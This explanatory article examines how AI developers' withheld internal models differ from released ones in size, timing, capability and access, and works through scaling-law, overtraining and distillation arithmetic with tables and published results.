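# The gap between AI developers' largest internal models and the smaller models they release

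## What is the gap between internal and released models?

The gap between internal and released models is the difference between what an AI developer can run on its own machines and what the public can buy or download. Companies that develop large language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train more models than they release. Some unreleased models are failed experiments. Employees use others for months before customers can, or use them to train the smaller models that customers eventually get. Most of the public argument about whether bigger models are still worth building is based on released models.

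### What "larger" means

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. During training, an algorithm feeds the model text in tokens (units of roughly a word or part of a word) and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to improve the model's prediction of the next token. The first stage, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of general material. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which introduced a family of downloadable models, reports more than 30 trillion tokens of training data, including images and video. Later training, called post-training, uses narrower material. It includes training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is running the trained model to produce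 output.

Training and inference both require arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes roughly four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model, so training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and then 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for every token it reads or writes. The developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every request, in proportion to the number of parameters. If the product is popular, this is a strong reason to sell a small model.

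Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design and so have two parameter counts, total and active. Much of the network in such a model consists of parallel blocks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total, but its expert layers send each token to one shared expert and one of 128 others, so only 17 billion parameters are active for any given token. All 400 billion must be held in memory, but processing a token takes only about 34 billion operations, two per active parameter, compared with 800 billion for a conventional model of the same total size. The formula for training compute also uses active parameters. Llama 4 Scout has 17 billion active parameters too, but only 109 billion in total, so Maverick is larger than Scout by total parameters and the same size by active parameters.

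In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs or output probabilities of a teacher model. The teacher is usually larger, and the student is often the model the developer releases. For example, Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick using Llama 4 Behemoth as the teacher. Meta previewed Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters, but did not release it.

### Size, time, capability and access

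The phrase "internal model" has two senses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any model that a developer's staff use for sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not customers can use it too. Most earlier writers reserved it for systems that only the developer can use. The narrower notion is that of a withheld model, which a company has trained and uses but does not make generally available.

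A withheld model may be larger than the released one, exist earlier, do better on some task, or already be available to a few chosen customers. These gaps in size, time, capability and access do not imply one another, though people discussing "secret models" tend to treat them as if they did.

An internal model can be available earlier than the released one without being larger. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes, citing OpenAI's own documentation, that GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its public release in March 2023. Further tuning during such a period changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number, so employees had an earlier version of GPT-4 of the same size. Such early internal use is common. Anthropic's staff, for example, used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during its late-stage training.

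Two products with the same parameters can differ in who has access to them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, sold at the same price. Fable went on general sale, while Mythos, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a Fable user's request as touching on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts at distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. That happens in under 5% of sessions, but anyone who tested Fable's hacking skill from outside would largely be testing the safeguards and Opus, and would find a capability gap that isn't caused by a difference in size. On 12 June 2026, days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both products under a US export control directive, though their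 parameters had not changed. The successors of November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one model, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Employees can also get more out of a model that outsiders can nominally use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers configure to comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to read private code or launch training runs. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, adds that price and rate limits can leave the developer as the only one able to run a publicly sold model at the volume that serious research needs.

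Capability can differ because one version thinks for longer. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, taking hours over its problems. The following month, Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) announced a faster "variation" for subscribers, which reached bronze level on the same olympiad in internal tests. A small group of mathematicians and academics received the gold version. Google said the method explores many ideas in parallel with extended thinking time. It did not mention a difference in size, and there may be none.

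OpenAI also had a model that summer that performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei called the model experimental and wrote that the company planned to release nothing with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5 came out in August without that level of ability. *The Hidden AI Frontier* uses the episode as its opening example of systems well ahead of what the public can use. The episode is good evidence of a lead in time and capability, but very weak evidence that the internal model was larger, because Wei's statement was about what the model could do and when others would get it.

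A large internal model, especially an old one, is not necessarily more capable than smaller released models. Glenn Lockwood's online notes on *Llama 4* say that Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly. By late 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, with 70 and 123 billion parameters, were outscoring the original GPT-4. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion.

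A small, strong released model also does not imply a hidden teacher model. Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which Meta kept the same size as Llama 2 70B but trained with more compute by using more data. Overtraining, which means training a model on more data than would give the lowest loss for the same compute, can produce a model that is cheap to run even if the developer has no larger model.

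Internal and released models often differ in several ways at once, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. OpenAI's o3 is an example. In December 2024 a preview version scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and 88% with the compute limits lifted. The o3 released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low compute setting and 53% at medium. According to The Decoder, OpenAI explained that the released model was smaller. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists other differences that OpenAI had confirmed. The released model used less compute at inference, was tuned for chat and product use, and was not trained directly on the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas the preview had trained on 75% of it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 35-point drop from 76% to 41% was due to the model's smaller size.

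### Why disputes over scaling depend on it

The scaling dispute is about how much better a model gets when a developer makes it, say, ten times larger, and whether the improvement is worth the money. To answer this, outsiders need a series of models with known sizes and scores. They can get scores for closed models on sale but seldom know their sizes, and they usually know neither for withheld models.

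Parameter counts rose from 117 million in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. By the end of 2024 they had fallen, by Erdil's guess, to about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while benchmark scores kept rising. Three explanations are hard to tell apart from outside because each would produce much the same sequence of product names, prices and scores. Developers may have stopped finding larger models worthwhile and found better uses for their compute. They may still have been training very large models, but using them to train the smaller ones they sold. Or a developer may have trained a large model, found it disappointing and shelved it. Erdil thought it likely that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were distilled from larger models, though he also gave reasons for the shrinkage that don't involve distillation, such as the surge in demand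 for inference after GPT-4.

Published comparisons of AI models also leave out unreleased ones. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026), Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It found an average lag of four months since January 2026, but cautioned that the true lag is probably longer because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Leaving out unreleased models can only understate the closed developers' lead, but it could bias estimates of how much models gain from size in either direction, because a withheld model may have performed very well or very poorly.

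Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their internal and public models belong to the same family, and whether one is a fine-tuned or distilled variant of another. They want this for safety reasons, because traits can pass from a model to its successors, but it would also show researchers who study scaling whether a released model was distilled from a larger one. They acknowledge that disclosure could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release, and suggest informing auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, voluntarily published an essay with figures on the company's pretraining progress, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026).

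### Three grades of evidence

Claims about internal models vary widely in reliability. The most reliable are developers' own statements, such as Meta's that it used Behemoth to teach Maverick or Anthropic's that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model. A developer knows its own parameter counts, and a specific false claim in an official document would at least be embarrassing. But developers also choose what to disclose. Google gave medal levels for Deep Think but no sizes. When Meta announced that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks, Behemoth was still in training and outsiders could not test it.

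Reports from unnamed sources are weaker evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people for the news site Axios. Freedom Bunker, a much less reliable outlet, summarises the story as describing unreleased models "far more capable than anything they have shipped". With that many sources, the story probably has some basis. But employees' alarm about what a model can do is evidence of its capability and doesn't show that it is larger.

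Anonymous testimony can also be a forecast that is easy to mistake for a fact. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one interviewee predicted that companies will train a base model, withhold it because selling it is uneconomic and would let rivals distil it, and "distill it themselves to their cheaper models". Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed what companies would do with research-capable models, half expected companies to keep them internal and 20% expected public deployment. These are informed opinions about the future, so they cannot show that any particular released model was distilled from a withheld one.

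Outside estimates are the weakest grade of evidence, even when done carefully. Erdil inferred GPT-4o's size from how fast OpenAI served it and how much it charged. He estimated 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth of GPT-4's size, and warned that he could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. The range also assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model. If that figure is wrong, an estimate of GPT-4o as a fraction of it is wrong in the same proportion, even if the reasoning about speed and price is good.

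## Why train a small model on more data than is compute-optimal?

The small, strong models on the market may be the result of overtraining rather than of learning from a larger, hidden teacher model. The developer spends more on training to save on inference. How much this saves overall depends on how much extra data a smaller model needs to match a larger one, which researchers have measured in hundreds of training runs.

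### How size and data trade off

Developers measure a model's quality during pretraining by its loss. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers report the average over a large body of text. Lower is better, and a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula to the results:

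L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite data. Both exponents are about a third, so doubling the parameters or the data cuts the corresponding term by a little over a fifth.

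A training budget of C FLOP fixes the product of the parameter count N and the token count D, since C ≈ 6ND, so a developer can add parameters only by training on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for the budget. At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1% more tokens, or αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The earlier advice, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), was to train very large models on a relatively modest amount of data and stop well before the loss levelled off. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The same source traces the advice to Kaplan's method, which extrapolated from the early part of training runs and so favoured large models trained for few steps.

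Hoffmann's team found instead that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, which in practice meant about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Developers therefore had a reason to make models smaller after 2022, regardless of running costs. Erdil counts this among the causes of the fall in model size after GPT-4, but notes that it was a one-time correction.

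The constants in the Chinchilla paper were wrong, although its recommendation was sound. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in one of the paper's charts and refitted the formula. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that DeepMind had used. Rounding caused part of the error. The rest came from an optimiser that stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The new fit agrees with the 20-token rule, and its constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

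These values give Chinchilla a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. The second and third terms, the penalties for limited size and limited data, are about equal. A model with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and a quarter of Chinchilla's data has a size penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.125. Its loss is higher, at 1.992, because Gopher had too many parameters for its data.

### The break-even point

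The 20-token rule ignores what a model costs to run. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fix the loss that the developer wants to reach and look for the cheapest combination of N and D over the model's whole life:

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2N × tokens served

Served tokens include both users' prompts and the model's output. If the developer serves no tokens, the best model is the compute-optimal one. As the number of served tokens grows, the best model gets smaller and is trained on more data. Sardana's team assumes that equally good models attract the same demand whatever their size, and that the developer can forecast this demand before training.

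Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss of 1.9739 with a model half its size, at 35 billion parameters. Halving the size multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.3478, or about 1.27, which raises it from 0.0815 to 0.1037. The data penalty has to fall by the same 0.0222, from 0.0752 to 0.0530, a factor of 1.42. Because this penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.3658, the developer needs 1.42^(1/0.3658) ≈ 2.6 times as much data, or about 3.65 trillion tokens.

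Training the smaller model takes 7.66 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.88 × 10²³, about 30% more, but serving each token takes 70 billion FLOP instead of 140 billion. The smaller model saves 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so it makes up for the extra 1.78 × 10²³ FLOP of training after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. After 10 trillion, its lifetime compute is 26% lower than the larger model's.

| Parameters | Training tokens for a loss of 1.974 | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Beats the 70B model after serving |
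|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | – |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion tokens |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,680 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 24 trillion tokens |
| below about 10.7 billion | no amount is enough | – | – | never |

The first halving takes little extra compute because the starting point is close to the optimum, where moderate changes in the mix of parameters and data make little difference to the loss. The second halving needs eight times as much data as the first and four times as much training compute. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds the two original penalties combined, so even infinite data would not make up the difference.

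Popular services pass the first break-even point very quickly. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They put that at twice the volume of OpenAI's API, its paid interface for developers, at the end of March. At those rates, Fireworks would process 2.5 trillion tokens in an hour and a half, and OpenAI's API would take three hours. A single current model would take longer to break even, because both companies spread their traffic over many models and current models train on far more than 1.4 trillion tokens. But the break-even point grows only in proportion to the training data. The formula gives nearly the same percentages for any compute-optimal starting model, so a developer that halved the size of a model trained on 30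 trillion tokens would break even after serving roughly 50 trillion.

The smaller model pays off even earlier when measured in money rather than FLOP. A model generates one token at a time, and at each step much of a chip's arithmetic capacity may sit idle while parameters arrive from memory. Sardana's team assumes that chips run at 50% of capacity in training and 1% when generating output. A compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more FLOP than the best alternative of equal quality, but under these assumptions it costs 36% more. The 1% figure is pessimistic for a busy service, which can use more of its chips' capacity by processing many users' requests together. Still, an operation almost always costs more in generation than in training, so the threshold of 2.5 trillion tokens is probably too high.

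### How far developers go

Developers of open models overtrain them heavily. Here are some of the ratios, calculated from total parameters except where noted:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | – | 1–2 | *Agentic Large Language Models* |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | *Agentic Large Language Models* |
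| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | Sardana and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | Sardana and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | Sardana and colleagues |
| Qwen2-72B (2024) | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 96 | Epoch AI |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 | Epoch AI |

As is common, Meta trained both Llama 3 models on the same amount of data, so the smaller one has by far the higher ratio of data to parameters. Nvidia's Nemotron, the largest model in the table, is close to compute-optimal.

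For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters one counts. Databricks released DBRX in 2024 after training it on 12 trillion tokens, or 91 per parameter according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of open models. That figure counts all 132 billion parameters, but only 36 billion are active, which gives 333 tokens per active parameter. The loss formula comes from conventional models, so neither count fits it exactly.

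By August 2025, the typical recent open model was trained on about 400 tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The number of tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. It can also vary widely within a model family. The data mixture for Meta's Llama 4 family, from the same year, held more than 30 trillion tokens. One pass over that mixture would give about 1,800 tokens per active parameter for Scout or Maverick, which each have 17 billion active parameters, and about 100 for Behemoth, the unreleased teacher model with 288 billion.

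A high ratio of training tokens to parameters suggests that the developer cared about the cost of inference. It does not rule out distillation from a teacher model, because a developer can both overtrain and distil a model, as Meta did with Maverick.

### The limits of overtraining

For large models, developers run out of data while training a smaller model on more of it would still save money. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the example needs 29 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta assembled for Llama 4, just to match a model from 2022. A developer whose compute-optimal model uses 30 trillion tokens would need about 75 trillion to match it with a model half the size, and more than 500 trillion with one a quarter the size. Distillation, the other way to make a small model, becomes more attractive when fresh text is this scarce.

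The 29 trillion figure is uncertain. With the Chinchilla paper's original constants, the quarter-size model would need only 6.7 trillion tokens. The refitted constants are more credible, since the original team has acknowledged the error. But even in the new fit, the estimate of B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, and the calculation extrapolates to ratios that very few of the underlying runs approached.

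Experiments at high ratios suggest that the formula, if anything, overestimates the benefit of extra data. Sardana's team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs would predict. As the team included runs at higher ratios, the fitted curves became flatter, but none matched the smallest model's long runs well. A formula in which model size and data interact, instead of adding up separately, may work better. In *Skaling* (2026), such a formula more than halved the error in predicting the effect of more data on one large set of runs.

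In the Chinchilla formula, a small model's loss keeps falling as training data increases, but never below a floor of E + A/N^α. The model can therefore improve without a plateau and still never match a larger model whose loss is below that floor. Sardana's team saw no plateau, but this doesn't justify their conclusion that they had no evidence for a critical size below which a small model can never catch up. Testing for a critical size would require checking whether the small model's floor is above a particular larger model's loss.

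The effects of overtraining are predictable at moderate ratios of tokens to parameters. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues trained about 100 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. According to Sardana's team, loss followed reliable scaling laws across that range and was a good guide to performance on practical tasks.

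A model with a low pretraining loss may still not make a good product. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining and tuned each to follow instructions. Before tuning, the model kept improving with more data. After tuning, though, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2–3% worse on several benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and no better than one trained on 1.5 trillion.

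They think this happens because long pretraining makes the parameters more fragile. When they added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters of smaller models they had trained themselves, it did steadily more damage the longer the models had been pretrained. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its fragility increases. Later, the added fragility outweighs the improvement, and the loss after any fixed disturbance starts to rise again. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, had a similar effect.

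It is unclear how much this matters for commercial models. The decline in OLMo-1B began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in a 7-billion-parameter model up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter, so they may not have trained it for long enough. Llama 3 8B is closer to OLMo-1B's ratio, at 1,875 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues also left reinforcement learning to future work, although it now makes up a large part of post-training.

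### Long reasoning and harder problems

Reasoning models strengthen the case for small models because they write many tokens before they answer. If a model generates 10 reasoning tokens for each token the user sees, as in Erdil's example, users see only about 230 billion of the 2.5 trillion tokens in the break-even example. Speed also matters more, because a chatbot only had to write as fast as people read, but users of a reasoning model have to wait for text they never see. A shortage of chips further strengthens the case. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

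Allowing a model several attempts at each question can shift the optimum further toward small, overtrained models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fix one budget for training and another for answering each question. A model with N parameters gets k attempts, where 2Nk equals the answering budget, so a model a tenth of the size gets ten times as many attempts. They fitted scaling laws to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters each and found that the best choice was always much smaller and more overtrained than Chinchilla's. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters succeeded on 49.9% of items, against 27.3% for the best Chinchilla-style model, which had 455 million parameters. The best overtrained models still did better after fine-tuning, but the optimal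 amount of overtraining under the fitted laws was somewhat lower, as Springer's results would suggest.

The scoring helps the small models a great deal because an item counts as solved if any of the k attempts is correct. On the budget of 2 billion FLOP per token, the 37-million-parameter model gets about 27 attempts and the larger one about two. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly has a 75% chance of at least one success in 27 independent tries. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, objects to this way of counting in general, because a user receives one answer and doesn't benefit from a correct one that the system failed to select. The result carries over best to tasks where answers can be checked cheaply and reliably, such as code with good tests, though the developer still has to pay for the checking.

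A similar trade-off applies to reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts at each training task. A model half the size can produce twice as many attempts for the same compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats the number of trainable parameters, the number of attempts and the length of each attempt as competing uses of one compute budget.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily favour overtraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. According to their fitted law, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, but the best number of pretraining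 tokens stays close to the Chinchilla amount. Their models are tiny, and their budget covers only training. Even so, the result suggests that the preference for small models comes mostly from the cost of serving them, and less from reinforcement learning.

A larger model can be the better choice for hard problems. Erdil expects the larger of two models to do better as the inference budget for each grows, even if the smaller one is better value on a tight budget. A small model may become incoherent over a long text or lack the pattern recognition that a difficult problem needs, in which case more attempts help little. Better hardware also favors larger models, because it lets a developer buy more inference for the same money. Chips with more memory make it practical to serve very large models and to use reinforcement learning on them.

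For these reasons Erdil predicted in December 2024 that models would stop shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years. He thought existing hardware could serve even a model with 100 trillion parameters, at about $3,000 per million output tokens. At that price it would compete with human labour, and he guessed most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

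## How does a large model teach a smaller one, and when is the teacher worth its cost?

Distillation can give a small model more information per token than ordinary training does, so the model needs less text to reach a given quality. This helps a developer who has run out of text for overtraining, but the developer needs to have or train a teacher model, and then run it.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

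In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies one correct answer at each position, the token that actually came next. A teacher model supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The student trains on a weighted mix of the two signals:

loss = (1 − λ) × (−ln p_next) + λ × τ² × (−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the student's probability for token i, qᵢ is the teacher's, and p_next is the student's probability for the token that came next. The mixing weight λ runs from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (pure distillation). The temperature τ applies only to the second term. It divides the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, so a τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The factor τ² keeps the second term's influence roughly constant when τ changes.

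Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat", and only three tokens could follow the second "the":

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from ordinary training | Push from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| sofa | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| moon | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

With τ = 1, the first term is −ln 0.50 = 0.693. The second is 0.70 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.609 + 0.05 × 1.204 = 0.948, and an equal mix of the two is 0.820. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would have a second term of 0.746, because the teacher spreads its probability over several possible next tokens. Training can therefore lower the student's second term by at most 0.202, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

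The last two columns show how training pushes the student's raw scores up or down. Each push is the target probability minus the student's current one. Ordinary training pushes "sofa" down because this sentence ended differently, even though cats do sit on sofas. Other training sentences will push it back up, and after enough of them the student reaches a sensible probability. The teacher's probabilities already average over many such sentences, so a student that learns from them needs fewer.

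In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly at Apple, tested temperature and mixing weight on language models. A temperature of 1 worked best at every size, and temperatures above 3 hurt performance, particularly for small students. The mixing weight hardly mattered above 0.5 unless the teacher was weak, so the team used pure distillation for its main experiments. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed* (2026), Lu and Liu generally got better results from a mix, with more weight on the teacher when it was stronger.

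Saving the teacher's probabilities takes a great deal of storage. Apple's models have a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, so each position in the text needs about 129 kilobytes. For 2 trillion tokens that comes to about 260 petabytes, which Busbridge and colleagues compare to the first ten years of data from the Large Hadron Collider. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11 under pure distillation. With λ = 0.7, the student's loss was within 0.01 of its loss with the full probabilities. At eight bytes per entry, the truncated probabilities would need about 2 petabytes.

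### Other ways to use a teacher

A developer can also train the student in the ordinary way on text the teacher writes. The students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, learned this way. The method doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, so a customer or rival who can only buy a model's output can use it too. If the teacher samples from its probabilities, it writes "mat" 70% of the time, and the student gets the same information as before but more slowly, one token at a time. If the teacher always writes its most likely token, the student never sees the alternatives. Apple's 198-million-parameter students became overconfident when they trained only on the teacher's top choice, and more training made this worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses teacher-written text as a first demonstration, but lists training on probabilities among the better methods.

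A third option is to use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores each, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The student gets only one score for a 1,000-token answer, whereas the first method gives it a set of probabilities for every token. But the student can in principle surpass the teacher, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. The student may also learn to exploit the teacher's grading mistakes.

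In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities at every position of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This addresses a weakness of the first two methods, which train the student only to continue text it didn't write. When that student later writes on its own, an early mistake can lead to kinds of text it never trained on.

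Many on-policy methods reverse the KL divergence, weighting each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. In the cat example, the reversed divergence is 0.325, compared with 0.202 for the standard version, almost entirely because the student gives "moon" 30% and the teacher gives it 5%. In Apple's tests on ordinary web text, a 546-million-parameter student did worse with the reversed version, reaching a loss of 2.70 compared with 2.42 for the standard one. This result is weak evidence about training on text the student wrote itself. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also cautions that the known scaling relationships for distillation come from pretraining on existing text. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) begins to address the on-policy case. It fits curves to training runs for different teacher–student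 pairs and tests whether the curves predict the results at a scale left out of the fit.

In codistillation, the student learns while the teacher is still training. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick this way. The teacher already has to compute its probabilities for each piece of text as part of its own training, which takes about a third of its training compute. A student that trains on the same text at the same time can use those probabilities without any extra teacher compute, and nobody has to store them.

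The drawback of codistillation is that the teacher starts out weak. Lu and Liu used finished teachers, but some had trained so briefly that they resemble a teacher early in a longer run. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on only 10 billion tokens improved a 1.7-billion-parameter student's benchmark scores by 0.9%, compared with 4.3% after 30 billion tokens. The best value of λ, the weight on the teacher, rose from 0.4 to 0.6, so a developer using codistillation would probably want to start with a low λ and raise it.

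### Apple's distillation law

The Chinchilla formula predicts a model's loss from its size and data. Busbridge and colleagues looked for a similar formula for students, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the student's size and data under a fixed teacher, then the teacher's size and data under a fixed student, and finally both together. The resulting law, fitted to 697 distillation runs, is:

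L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and N and D are the student's parameters and training tokens. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Everything after the first L_T is the student's shortfall relative to the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The middle bracket switches between two regimes, depending on how L_T compares with L₀. The fitted constants are c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315, f₁ = 0.090, A = 2243, B = 24181, α = 0.321, β = 0.637 and γ = 0.764.

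The law's predictions are within about 1% of the measured losses. But it cannot reproduce the team's own observation that a student sometimes beats a weak teacher, because its formula never puts the student's loss below the teacher's.

These are the law's predictions for a student with 198 million parameters. All models in the table have 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
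|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 2.79 |
| 546 million parameters | 2.52 | 2.67 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.54 |
| 70 billion | 1.74 | 2.55 |
| 500 billion | 1.58 | 2.63 |

The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the teachers that Apple trained. The student's loss rises again in those rows, an effect called the capacity gap. The 500-billion-parameter teacher is by far the best model in the table, but it produces a worse student than the 1.82-billion-parameter teacher does.

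The law includes the teacher's loss but not its size. When the team trained teachers of different sizes on different amounts of data, teachers with equal losses produced equally good students. A small overtrained teacher is therefore as useful as a large one with the same loss, and it takes less compute to run. For the same reason, one can't infer how large a teacher was from how strong its student is.

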